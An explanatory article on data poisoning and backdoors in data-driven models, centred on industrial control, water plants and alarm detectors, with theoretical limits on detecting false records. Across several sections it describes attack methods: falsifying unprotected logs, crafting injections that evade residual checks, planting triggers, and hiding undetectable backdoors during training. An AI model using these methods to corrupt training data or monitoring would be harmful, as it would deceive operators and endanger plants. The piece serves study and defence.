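# Data-driven models, unreliable data and the poisoning of training for abnormal conditions

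## How a data-driven model takes in data, and where false data can enter

A data-driven model is one that engineers fit to recorded data without building in the laws of the system it describes. The alarm software that monitors a water plant's sensors is often data-driven, and so are the image recognisers in cars and the language models behind chatbots. Such a model learns only from its training records, some of which may be false. Poisoning is the presence of false or misleading training records that change what a model learns. It is deliberate if someone planted the records and accidental otherwise.

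The damage matters most in abnormal conditions, which are states outside routine operation, such as a fault, an attack, an emergency or a rare kind of case, for which few or no training records exist. This raises the questions of when a model can tell reliable data from unreliable data, and what false records train it to do in an emergency when it cannot. Proofs establish what any method can or cannot do under stated assumptions. Laboratory experiments show what planted records did to particular detectors, controllers and language models. Incidents and surveys show what has gone wrong in actual use, though seldom how often. Tests of defences show how much damage they prevented against the attacks the testers thought to try.

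### Fitting a model to records

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Training is the stage at which an algorithm sets them, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines it as learning the parameters that minimise error on the training data. In the commonest case the quantity to minimise is a plain average over n records:

average error = (error on record 1 + error on record 2 + … + error on record n) ÷ n

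The algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps until this average stops falling. Nothing in the formula represents whether a record is true, so a reading from a broken gauge carries the same weight, 1/n, as a reading from a good one, and the algorithm fits the parameters to both in the same way. Engineers can delete suspicious records or give them less weight, but they need some basis other than the formula for judging which records are reliable.

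Suppose a model must predict how fast a water tank fills when its inlet valve is open and its outlet pump is running. The true rate is 0.7 cubic metres an hour. Of a hundred records, 90 show this rate and ten, from a stuck sensor, show zero. If the error is the squared difference between prediction and record, the best single prediction is the mean, 0.63, which is 10% below the true rate. If all hundred records came from the stuck sensor, the best prediction would be zero, and the average error would also be zero even though the prediction is wrong.

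### The same tank under a conservation law

An engineer who knows some physics has another way to check that sensor. Water does not vanish, so the level in a tank can change only through what flows in and out. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, write this down for a tank of constant cross-section:

cross-section × rate of change of level = total inflow − total outflow

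Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026), in *BALLAST*, run a check of this type alongside a learned model of SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that researchers use to study attacks. Their nominal inflow is 2.5 cubic metres an hour and their nominal outflow is 1.8, so the stored volume should grow by 0.7 cubic metres an hour. They tolerate a discrepancy of 0.35. If a stuck sensor reports no growth, the discrepancy is 0.7, twice the tolerance, and the reading fails the check at once. It would fail even if ten years of logs agreed with it, because the check does not rely on past records. The learned model can show that a sensor is wrong only through other records, so it cannot do so when those are also false or missing.

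The physical check can also miss false data. With the same figures, a sensor that reports growth of 0.4 instead of 0.7 passes because it is off by only 0.3. The check also assumes that the flow figures are correct, so an attacker who falsifies level and flows together can keep the equation in balance. Nijsse and colleagues point out that such relations help only where the plant has meters, and that pumps and valves can briefly violate them while switching. They cite an audit in which such relations flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 recorded attacks in SWaT. The rest affected unmetered stages or stayed within ordinary noise.

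*Digital Twin* (Rasheed, San and Kvamsdal, 2019) surveys computer models that run alongside physical equipment. It reports that data-driven models can learn from long operating histories that equations struggle to use, and that they improve as data accumulate. But bias in the data carries over into their predictions, and they generalise poorly to unfamiliar problems. The survey recommends combining data-driven models with equations, which serve as a built-in sanity check on the learned part. A water plant can use this check, but a language model has no conservation law to test a false document against.

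Where physics cannot be used to check the data, the outside evidence has to be about the records themselves. Protected data are records known, for reasons outside the dataset, to be unaltered, for instance because they were stored on a device that no intruder could reach. They matter because, as *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves, data open to arbitrary tampering cannot be used on their own to certify whether anyone tampered with them.

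### False records in training, false inputs afterwards

False data can reach a model during training or in the inputs it receives afterwards, and the two cases are easy to confuse. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, illustrates the first with an attacker who slips manipulated images into the training set of a traffic-sign recogniser. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but it reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an American expert report from the National Academies, recounts a similar 2018 demonstration of the second case, in which researchers put stickers on stop signs and a recogniser took them for speed-limit signs. Nobody had tampered with the training data. The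 researchers had designed the stickers to exploit a weakness in a finished model. Removing the manipulated images and retraining would address the first fault but not the second.

The sticky-note case is a backdoor, which is learned misbehaviour that appears only when a particular condition is present. That condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, an object or a sensor pattern. NIST notes that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would notice the misbehaviour, and that a backdoor attacker has to act twice, first to plant the records and later to present the trigger. In an industrial plant, the attacker may not need the second step, because if the trigger is a sensor pattern that a real fault produces, the fault will present it.

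False inputs can also reach a finished model without an attacker. The National Academies mention noisy ultrasound scans from inexperienced operators, and models that lose accuracy on scans from a different make of MRI machine. *Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System* (2019) describes a deliberate case, in which an attacker changed a tank-level reading on a testbed from 48% to 40%. The controller treated 40% as critically low, opened the inlet and sent no water onward, and the tank overflowed. The experimenters had to work out the true level from the mass balance because the sensor no longer gave it. This controller used set level thresholds, but a false input can cause any controller, learned or not, to act wrongly.

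Only the data-driven model can also carry false data forward into its later versions. Plants store their readings in a database called a historian, and engineers often use it to train the next version of a model. Online retraining updates a deployed model at intervals with data it has gathered in use, so a false input can later become a false training record. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that models lose accuracy as a plant changes and advises operators to keep refining them with new data. It also tells operators to plan for data poisoning. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues assume an attacker who can poison up to 10% of the historian records used for retraining. The share of training records that are false is called the contamination rate.

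Attackers can introduce false data at several points. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) considers an attacker who interferes while an experiment is being recorded or changes the log afterwards. Where several plants train a shared detector without showing each other their data, a single compromised plant can train on fabricated readings and send in the result. For models that learn from the internet, an attacker can plant documents where the developers will collect them. Buying data from a reputable supplier gives only limited protection. As Berghoff and colleagues observe, cryptography can show that nobody altered a dataset in transit, but not that the dataset was correct when it left the supplier.

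False data can also enter by accident. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide by refinery engineers and academics, lists pressure taps that plug up in the cold, sensors calibrated for conditions that no longer hold, and laboratory instruments that drift slowly from the true value until someone recalibrates them. Some stored values were never measured. Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues (2023), presenting the guide at a control-engineering congress, showed a "process yield" that the software sets to zero whenever the feed rate drops below a threshold, whatever the real yield. They also showed a faulty flow meter that read close to zero while its valve was wide open. Anyone who looked only at the meter would have concluded that the plant had shut down, when it was still running. Labels can also be wrong, as when someone labels a fault as routine operation. Berghoff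 and colleagues put unintentional label errors as high as 30% in some datasets.

A model can also get cause and effect wrong when every record is accurate. In a distillation column, returning more liquid to the top (raising the reflux) makes the product purer. Lim and colleagues retell an example from 1991 in which an engineer fitted a model to plant data and found the opposite. The operators had been raising the reflux whenever purity fell, so high reflux and low purity appeared together in the log. The model described the log correctly, but a controller that used it to choose actions would cut the reflux just when purity was falling and make the upset worse.

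NIST reserves the word "poisoning" for the work of an adversary, whereas CISA writes of "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". The wider usage fits the mechanism better, because the average that the algorithm minimises does not depend on why a record is false. Intent does affect how much harm the false data can do, because an attacker, unlike a plugged pressure tap, can choose which records to falsify.

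### Why abnormal conditions are the weak place

Industrial plants are designed to run steadily, so their logs mostly record the same few states. Nijsse and colleagues say that a single plant has virtually no labelled records of attacks, and CISA lists the difficulty of capturing "safety-related edge cases" among the obstacles to good data. When true records of an emergency are scarce, each false record has more influence, because a handful can outnumber the true ones while remaining a negligible share of the whole log.

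Routine data cleaning can make this worse. A common rule discards any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. It will remove some readings from broken sensors, but it will also remove accurate readings from a real emergency, which are extreme by nature, and keep any false reading that looks ordinary. Lim and colleagues similarly warn that filters that delete low values to remove shutdowns can also delete the traces of process upsets.

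Ordinary testing will not reveal the problem either. Engineers usually test a model on records held back from the same collection, so if the collection has few emergencies, the test does too. The recogniser with the sticky-note backdoor passes because no test image has a sticky note. Even with clean data, a good score is weak evidence of how a model will perform in unfamiliar conditions. Rasheed and colleagues write that a learned replacement for the equations only learns to interpolate between what it has seen. The National Academies give an example from drone racing, in which a learned controller beat a human champion by half a second, but humans easily outperformed it once the track had changed a little.

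Because examples of attacks and faults are scarce, many alarm systems are trained without them. A normal-only detector is an alarm model that is trained on records assumed to be normal and flags whatever departs from them. One standard design, the reconstruction autoencoder, compresses a short window of sensor readings and then tries to rebuild it. After training on routine operation, it rebuilds routine windows well and unfamiliar ones badly, and it raises an alarm when the rebuilding error passes a threshold. This method depends on the training records actually being normal. Nijsse and colleagues study attackers who insert the readings of an attack into those records. The detector learns to rebuild these readings accurately, so the error stays low and it raises no alarm when the real attack comes. A leak that nobody noticed during the training period could have the same effect.

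### Scoring a detector

Plain accuracy is nearly useless for judging such a system. If 20 of 10,000 hours are abnormal, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.8% of the time. But its missed-detection rate (or false-negative rate), the share of abnormal events for which it raises no alarm, is 100%.

Researchers therefore often report the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector both catches most abnormal events and raises few false alarms:

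F1 = 2 × caught events ÷ (2 × caught events + false alarms + missed events)

The silent detector has an F1-score of 0. One that catches 15 of the 20 abnormal hours and raises five false alarms scores 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. But the formula gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed abnormal hour, although the missed hour is worse for a plant. A detector that catches all 20 hours but raises 13 false alarms scores 40 ÷ 53, which is also about 0.75. Judging safety therefore also requires the missed-detection rate, which is 25% for the detector with five false alarms and zero for the one with 13.

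## Proofs that a dataset alone cannot show which records are false

Calculating missed-detection rates and F1-scores requires knowing which hours were really abnormal. An operator whose only evidence is a log that an attacker may have altered does not know this, and researchers have proved that in several settings no algorithm can reliably work it out from the log. The simplest of these proofs describes two situations, one honest and one not, that produce exactly the same records. An algorithm therefore gives the same answer in both situations and is wrong in one of them.

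### Two plants with the same log

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* applies this strategy to linear systems, a standard simplified description of a plant. The state of the plant is a short list of numbers. The next state is a fixed matrix times the present state, plus another fixed matrix times the control input. The sensor readings are a third matrix, C, times the state, so each row of C determines how one sensor's reading depends on the state. The operator knows none of these matrices and has only logs of past inputs and readings. The input logs and some of the sensor logs are in protected storage. The other sensor logs are unprotected, and an attacker may have changed any of their numbers by any amount. The operator knows which logs are unprotected, but not whether anyone has changed them.

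Two hypothetical plants each have a temperature sensor, whose log is protected, and a pressure sensor, whose log is not. In plant A, the pressure is always 2x, where x is the temperature, and the pressure log is accurate. In plant B, the pressure is always 3x, but an attacker has subtracted x from every logged pressure, so the log also shows 2x.

| Temperature x | True pressure in A | Logged pressure in A | True pressure in B | Logged pressure in B |
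|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 60 |

Suppose the pressure must stay below 120, and the controller has to raise the temperature to 50, which is higher than any temperature in the log. The pressure will reach 100 in plant A, which is safe, and 150 in plant B, which is not. An algorithm that has only the log cannot tell the plants apart, because the two logs agree in every entry. If it approves the move in plant A, it also approves it in plant B.

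Proposition 1 of the paper generalises the example to any honest plant with an unprotected sensor and a second sensor whose readings are not all zero. Suppose another plant has the same dynamics, but its unprotected sensor reads the original value plus α times the second sensor's reading, where α is any positive number (α = 1 in the example). If an attacker subtracts α times the second sensor's log from the unprotected sensor's log, the new plant's altered log matches the original plant's honest log. A detector that passes even one honest log must therefore also pass some poisoned log. It can avoid this only by raising an alarm at every log, which makes it useless.

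The paper assumes an attacker who knows everything about the plant, and concedes that this is unrealistic. But the construction requires much less knowledge, since the attacker in plant B only has to read one column of the log and subtract it from another. For any multiple of the column the attacker subtracts, there is a plant whose unaltered log would look the same. A faulty gauge can have the same effect by accident, since one that shows two thirds of the true pressure also turns 3x into 2x.

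### What unprotected records are worth

Proposition 2 states that if the pressure log could contain anything, the plants consistent with the full log are exactly those consistent with the protected part alone. Any plant that fits the protected records also fits the full log, because the attacker could have made every change needed to turn that plant's true pressures into the recorded ones. For example, a plant in which pressure is 7x fits the table above if the attacker subtracted 5x from each pressure reading.

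Proposition 3 shows that unprotected records cannot improve the best worst-case performance a controller designer can achieve over every consistent plant and every possible attack. A design method that uses these records must also handle the case in which they are all zeros and carry no information, where it can do no better than a method that uses only the protected records. It need not do worse either, since it can ignore the unprotected records. The result applies only to worst-case guarantees. If the pressure log has not been falsified, an operator who discards it loses a good deal of useful information about the likely pressure.

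Proposition 4 concerns safety limits. It assumes that the protected sensors are enough to work out the state, and that at least one of them has a non-zero reading when the controller starts. If an unprotected reading has to stay within limits, then some plant consistent with the log breaks them at the first moment of operation. The proof reuses the construction from Proposition 1 with a large enough α. The real plant may still stay within its limits, as plant A does, but nobody can certify this from the log, because the log does not exclude the plants that would break them. The paper recommends keeping every reading that has a hard limit in protected storage.

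In the paper's simulation of the construction, a controller had to balance a pendulum on a moving cart, using 120 logged samples of the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and the cart's speed. Only the speed log was unprotected, and the attack subtracted the cart's position from it. A standard data-driven controller then lost control in all 20 trials. A controller that used only the protected logs followed its target well but broke the speed limit, because it had no trustworthy speed records.

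Two assumptions limit these results. The first is that the system has no noise, which probably favours the defender, since noise would make an attacker's changes harder to detect. The second, more important assumption is that readings taken while the controller is running are clean. Such readings are evidence from outside the log. In plant B, a live pressure of 30 at a temperature of 10 would contradict the logged 20 long before the plant reached 50. Secure DeePC, the paper's proposed remedy, relies on these live readings. They would not expose the faulty gauge, however, because its live readings are wrong in the same proportion as its logged ones.

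Knowing C would also change the result. If three gauges read 100, 100 and 80, an engineer who knows that all three measure the same pressure, and that at most one is false, can conclude that the third is wrong. A data-driven model is built without independent knowledge that the gauges should agree, and the third gauge may be correct if it sits behind a valve that lowers the pressure. Enough redundant sensors can expose a small number of corrupted ones in the model-based setting. In the data-driven setting, according to the paper, even a guarantee that the attacker reached only one log does not help. Plant B illustrates this, because the attacker changed only one log there.

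### False readings that satisfy a physical model

An attacker may also know how the sensors' readings relate to one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) studied the software that control centres use to monitor electricity grids in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. The false data in their study are inputs to a finished system based on a physical model, not training records.

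The control centre wants to know n quantities, such as the voltage angle at each node of the grid, and it has readings from m meters, where m is larger than n. In the usual linear approximation,

readings = H × state + meter errors

where H is a matrix that follows from the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. The software finds the state that best fits the readings, computes what the meters should have shown in that state, and compares this with what they did show. The difference is the residual. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the software reports a bad measurement.

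For example, three meters might measure two quantities whose true values, 10 and 4, are unknown to the control centre. The first two meters measure one quantity each and the third measures the difference, so the readings are 10, 4 and 6. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 15, the readings contradict each other, because 15 minus 4 is not 6. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 11, the readings are consistent and the control centre takes the first quantity to be 15.

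In general, an attacker who wants to shift the estimated state x̂ by an error c adds a = Hc to the readings z. The new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. If the true readings passed the test, the false ones pass it too, however large c is. Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always build such an attack. In the small example that is two meters, and any two will do.

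An attacker often needs far fewer meters. Liu and colleagues simulated standard test grids, the largest with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. To plant a chosen error in one chosen quantity, the attacker usually needed about ten of those meters. An attacker who would accept any error and could pick the weakest spot needed four. These figures assume the linear approximation and an attacker who knows H and can alter the readings before the software uses them. The researchers accept that both are difficult, since power companies keep such details secret, but they think it careless to assume that nobody could do it.

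A known physical structure makes it harder, though not impossible, to falsify data undetected. In the three-meter example, altering only one meter makes the readings contradict each other. If the attacker cannot alter the first two meters, any change to the third will be noticed. The operator of plant B has no such protection, because an attacker needs only one unprotected log, however many uncompromised sensors surround it.

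### A trigger is one more feature

Photographs have no counterpart to H. Someone who suspects a backdoor in an image recogniser usually looks for training pictures that differ suspiciously from the rest. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this search has no well-defined target. They define a feature as any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to a picture, such as "contains cat ears". "Contains the trigger" is a rule of the same form, so the definition does not distinguish features an attacker added from those already there.

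They give two main examples, both using ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the training pictures of cats. The pictures are still at least somewhat realistic, and their labels are still correct, but a model trained on them is more likely to answer "cat" when given a picture of something else wearing a hat. In the second, they left the training data unchanged. ImageNet has a class of tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to another picture is enough to make a model answer "tennis ball". By most definitions that is a backdoor, though nobody planted it. Deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on another collection, CIFAR-10. It is hard to say why a detector should flag the hats but not the tennis balls or antlers.

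*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) suggests that such cases are common. The researchers searched 56 downloaded models that they took to be trained on clean data and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. Existing scanners, built for planted backdoors, found at most 65. In one image model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture pushed 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues trace these weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training sets, and stress that an attacker can exploit them as easily as planted ones. A user may therefore want to remove them all, but finding a trigger does not show that anybody falsified a record.

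The same problem arises in a plant's log. Suppose a certain pressure pattern is always labelled "routine". The pattern may be harmless in this plant, or an attacker or a careless technician may have mislabelled a fault. The records are the same in both cases, so telling which is true takes some knowledge of the plant.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors must assume something about the data or the attack, for instance that poisoned pictures form a separate cluster or that the trigger is small. They support this with an argument and a set of demonstrations, not a theorem. The hats and tennis balls show that some triggers look like ordinary features, but they do not prove that no test could separate planted features from natural ones. The paper does prove that if the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and a certain approximation of the training process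 is accurate enough, then the solution of a particular optimisation problem picks out exactly the poisoned examples. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it changes the model's output a lot. The trigger may not meet this condition. In one of eight test settings, the training set held so many poisoned pictures that adding more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength fell to almost nothing. It recovered when the researchers trained on smaller subsets.

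*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem close to the argument. In its setup, a coin toss decides whether the training set is clean or contains a fixed share of backdoored records, and a detector must determine which. The detector has the whole training set and even an exact description of how often each possible record occurs in clean data. If the number of possible records is infinite, for every detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor against which it does no better than random guessing.

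When the number of possible records is finite, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set a detector needs, which grows roughly with the square root of that number. For greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible pictures has almost 1,900 digits. A detector that is wrong no more than a quarter of the time against every backdoor would need a number of training pictures with more than 900 digits, even if clean and backdoored pictures overlap by no more than 1%.

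The theorem is weaker than Proposition 1 in one respect. The logs of plants A and B defeat every detector, whereas this theorem shows only that each detector misses some backdoor, which a different detector might catch easily. If the detector also receives a description of the backdoored records, the task becomes an ordinary statistical test between two known alternatives. Pichler and colleagues therefore conclude that a working detector must build in some knowledge of the attack, explicitly or implicitly. They also observe that the published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how often the defences would raise an alarm on a clean one.

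### Dishonest training on honest data

Checking every record would not remove every backdoor, because whoever trains the model may be the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on its own data and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it adjust the last few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

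One backdoor construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot feasibly find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. Another construction applies to certain simple types of network and hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the complete model and all the training data. The company training the model uses the prescribed algorithm and the true data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training.

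This threat differs from poisoning because no record is false, and "undetectable" also means something different here. The logs of plants A and B are identical, so even unlimited computing power could not separate them. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues do leave a difference, but finding it would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would usually fail their standard of undetectability, because existing statistical tests pick up traces of such poisoning. That is compatible with the hats and tennis balls, since poisoned records often stand out but are not guaranteed to.

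### When a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs

A normal-only detector learns routine operation and flags everything else, so it seems not to need knowledge of the attack. Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this can work if all the training records are truthful, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as its training set grows. It must do so at a guaranteed rate in every situation under consideration, however common unfamiliar inputs are.

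Detection fails this standard if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a tank level of about 45% occurs in 10% of routine hours and in 50% of hours with a leak. If leaks occur in 1% of all hours, most such readings are routine, so the detector makes fewer errors by not raising an alarm at 45%. If leaks occur in half of all hours, it makes fewer errors by raising one. The right choice depends on how common leaks are, which a log of routine operation does not show.

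Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even without the overlap, for models of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. Neural networks of a fixed size are normally of this kind when there are infinitely many possible inputs. With finitely many possible inputs and no overlap, standard fully connected networks can succeed. Digital sensors do have finitely many possible readings, but this helps little in practice, since 50 sensors with 1,000 levels each allow 10¹⁵⁰ combinations. Fang and colleagues conclude that in practice "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to a measure of how well a detector ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. That measure does not depend on the alarm threshold,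 so choosing a better threshold does not avoid the problem.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that learning to detect abnormal readings can be impossible even when they don't overlap with routine ones. This holds even for models of unlimited complexity, and even if the amount of data needed may vary from one situation to another, because any finite log is consistent with infinitely many accounts of which other readings are routine. A reading that has never occurred before may be the first sign of a fault, or a routine state that the log happened not to include.

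But they also found natural conditions under which detection works, such as a gap between routine and fault readings. Suppose a gauge runs from 0 to 100 and fault readings always lie more than 5 points from every routine reading. Then any new reading within 5 points of a logged routine reading must be routine. The detector can accept those readings and flag the rest, and with enough logging it will rarely flag a routine reading. Detection also works if routine and fault readings don't overlap and either kind is spread smoothly enough over its range.

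These positive results assume that the log contains no false records. A single false record at 20 would make the detector in this example accept everything from 15 to 25, including leaks.

### Worst cases and typical data

Garov and Chaudhuri asked why detectors of unfamiliar inputs do reasonably well on standard tests when the theory had been so pessimistic. They suggest that real data may have helpful properties, such as gaps, and that the tests may use average cases while the proofs use the worst. This is plausible and consistent with the impossibility theorems, which prove that bad cases exist but not how often they occur. A detector that fails against some conceivable backdoor may still catch most of those that people actually plant, and Pichler and colleagues say explicitly that detection can work in specific scenarios.

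How reassuring this is depends on the source of the false records. A worst-case proof may be far too pessimistic for a drifting sensor, because nobody chooses which of its readings are false. An attacker is limited only by their knowledge and access, and the attack on plant B requires little of either.

Whether detection is possible also depends on the abnormal condition. Many popular tests of these detectors use unfamiliar pictures that differ clearly from the familiar ones, which leaves a gap that a detector can use. A slow leak begins with readings that also occur in routine operation, so the two overlap. An engineer who has no records of leaks cannot measure how far leak readings lie from routine ones. The gap that detection needs is therefore hardest to check for the conditions in which a missed alarm does the most harm.

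Any guarantee requires information that the records do not contain. This could be a stretch of log known to be clean, a known relation between sensors, or a limit on the share of false records, which does not require knowing which records are false.

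## Proofs of what can be filtered when most records are good

An operator who knows that at most 1% of a log is false, without knowing which 1%, can already rule out a great deal. Statisticians have studied this situation since the 1960s, usually with a model that Peter Huber proposed. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) uses it in a form that, with η for the contamination rate, reads

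observed data = (1 − η) × P + η × Q

Each record comes from P, the distribution of true records, with probability 1 − η, and otherwise from Q. Q can be any distribution and need not be known, so the model covers both a broken sensor and a clever attacker.

### Means, medians and the breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of false records that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. Suppose five readings of a tank's filling rate are 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 0.70. If one reading becomes 1,000, the mean jumps to about 200, but the median is at most 0.71. If two readings become 1,000, the median is at most 0.72, but three false readings can move it to any value. A single false record is therefore enough to break the mean, and its share of the log approaches zero as the log grows, while the median's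 breakdown point is about one half.

In a large log it is easy to calculate how far the median can move. If all the false readings lie above the true ones, the median settles where

(1 − η) × (share of true readings below it) = ½

At a contamination rate of 10%, the median can shift from the 50th to the 55.6th percentile of the true readings. In the earlier example of a tank with ten stuck readings in a hundred, the mean fell from 0.7 to 0.63, but the median would have stayed at 0.7.

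Without further information, no method can work reliably when half or more of the records are false, because the false half may be a shifted copy of the true half, and no one can tell from the data which is the original (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016). *Learning from Untrusted Data*, the paper that makes this point, also proves that if at least 51% of the records are true, and the true records have a limited spread, an efficient algorithm can estimate the average of every quantity at once. The error is of the same order as that spread however many quantities there are, so the result is promising even for a log with hundreds of sensors. False records that resemble the true ones shift the estimate only a little, and those that differ greatly can be detected and removed.

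As with the three-standard-deviation rule, the filter may remove true records from an emergency. Losing them would hardly change the estimate of the overall average, since they contribute so little to it.

### The limit for malicious errors

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li proved an exact limit on learning yes-or-no rules, such as whether a controller should close a valve. In their model, an algorithm draws training examples one at a time, and with probability η an adversary who knows everything about the algorithm replaces each example with anything they like. The algorithm must find, with high probability, a rule whose error rate on honest cases is below ε, whatever the mix of cases. No algorithm can do this once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), even with unlimited data and computing power. As Kearns and Li put it, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% error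 in the data.

The proof again uses two situations that produce the same records. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a simple version with only two kinds of case. One is common, with probability 1 − ε, and the other is rare, with probability ε. Two candidate rules agree on the common case and disagree on the rare one. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, they submit the rare case with the wrong answer. The algorithm then sees

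- the rare case with the right answer, with probability (1 − η) × ε
- the rare case with the wrong answer, with probability η

These are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). At that point the data look the same whichever rule is true, so an algorithm that succeeds under one rule fails under the other. If the adversary gets more turns than this, they can behave honestly in the extra ones.

Algorithms can in principle come close to this limit. Kearns and Li also showed that, with a finite set of candidate rules and enough data, picking the rule that disagrees least with the records works whenever η is below ε/4, though the search may take impractically long. Recent theory has not relaxed the limit. A survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), still gives a tolerable rate of malicious errors proportional to ε, and *Is nasty noise actually harder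 than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the contamination rate as essentially a lower bound on the achievable error in several adversarial models.

For most purposes this is good news, since a log with 0.2% false records still allows accuracy of well over 99%. But the adversary in the proof causes all the errors in the rare case. Kearns and Li remark that a learned rule may "ignore" very unlikely examples because they "contribute a negligible amount of error", and in a plant those examples may be the emergencies.

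### Two hundred records in a hundred thousand

Suppose a controller learns from a log of 100,000 records, of which 200 come from a dangerous overflow. In all 200, the operator shut the inlet, so the right action is "valve 0%". An attacker adds 200 false overflow records with the action "valve 100%". The contamination rate is then about 0.2% for the whole log (200 ÷ 100,200) but 50% among the 400 overflow records.

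If the model learns what to do in an overflow only from overflow records, and minimises squared error, it learns the mean action, a half-open valve. No operator ever did that, and the tank still overflows. Taking the median helps until there are as many false records as true ones. One more false record, the 201st, then changes the answer to "valve 100%". The median's breakdown point is still one half, but it applies to the overflow records rather than the whole log.

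Kearns and Li's limit gives a similar figure. A rule that is right in every routine case and wrong in every overflow has an overall error rate of only 0.2%. Since all of a rule's errors might fall among the abnormal cases, overall accuracy can guarantee that the rule gets at most half of them wrong only if the overall error rate, ε, is at most 0.001. The contamination rate must then stay below 0.001 ÷ 1.001, just under 0.1%, or about 100 false records.

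This is half the number in the overflow example because the theorem has to cover every mix of cases. The 200 abnormal records might consist of 100 overflows and 100 pump failures. An attacker who adds 100 false overflow records then makes the overflow data ambiguous, and the model can get half of the abnormal cases wrong. Those 100 records are 100 ÷ 100,100 of the log, which is ε/(1 + ε). If there were instead twenty kinds of emergency with ten records each, ten false records, or 0.01% of the log, would be enough to make any one kind ambiguous.

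Measuring errors separately for emergencies does not avoid the problem. Kearns and Li's original theorem measures them separately for the two classes and gives each class its own supply of examples. If "abnormal" is one of the classes, a rule that ignores it can no longer pass. But the contamination rate that matters is then the rate among the abnormal examples, which is 50% in the overflow example.

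Training for the worst-served group instead of the average is not enough either. Methods that do this, called distributionally robust, minimise the highest error over a range of plausible mixes of cases, so a rare group can count for as much as a common one. According to the survival-model paper, they are vulnerable to outliers. They give extra weight to records the model fits badly, which include false ones.

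In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the most efficient algorithm needs n clean records to get a particular case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n false records in a training set of N and still get that case right. In the example log of 100,000 records, one in 500 is an overflow, so an algorithm has to read about 500 records to meet one. The limit is then about 100,000 ÷ 500, or 200 false records. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simplified problems, including one in which the right answer to each case reveals nothing about the others and the model can only memorise. If the conjecture holds, a model that could work out from routine operation that an open inlet fills a tank would need fewer overflow records, and an attacker would have to plant more false ones.

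### Random mistakes and targeted attacks

Accidental errors usually do less harm, provided that they are spread evenly. Suppose each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. A rule with true error rate R disagrees with a record either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the rule is right and the label wrong:

disagreement = R × (1 − η) + (1 − R) × η = η + R × (1 − 2η)

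As long as η is below one half, a more accurate rule always has lower expected disagreement with the records. At η = 10%, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the records and a rule with a 5% error rate disagrees with 14%. In the overflow example, random errors at this rate, which is fifty times the attack's contamination rate, would spoil about 20 of the 200 true records and leave 180 correct, so most would still indicate that the valve should be shut.

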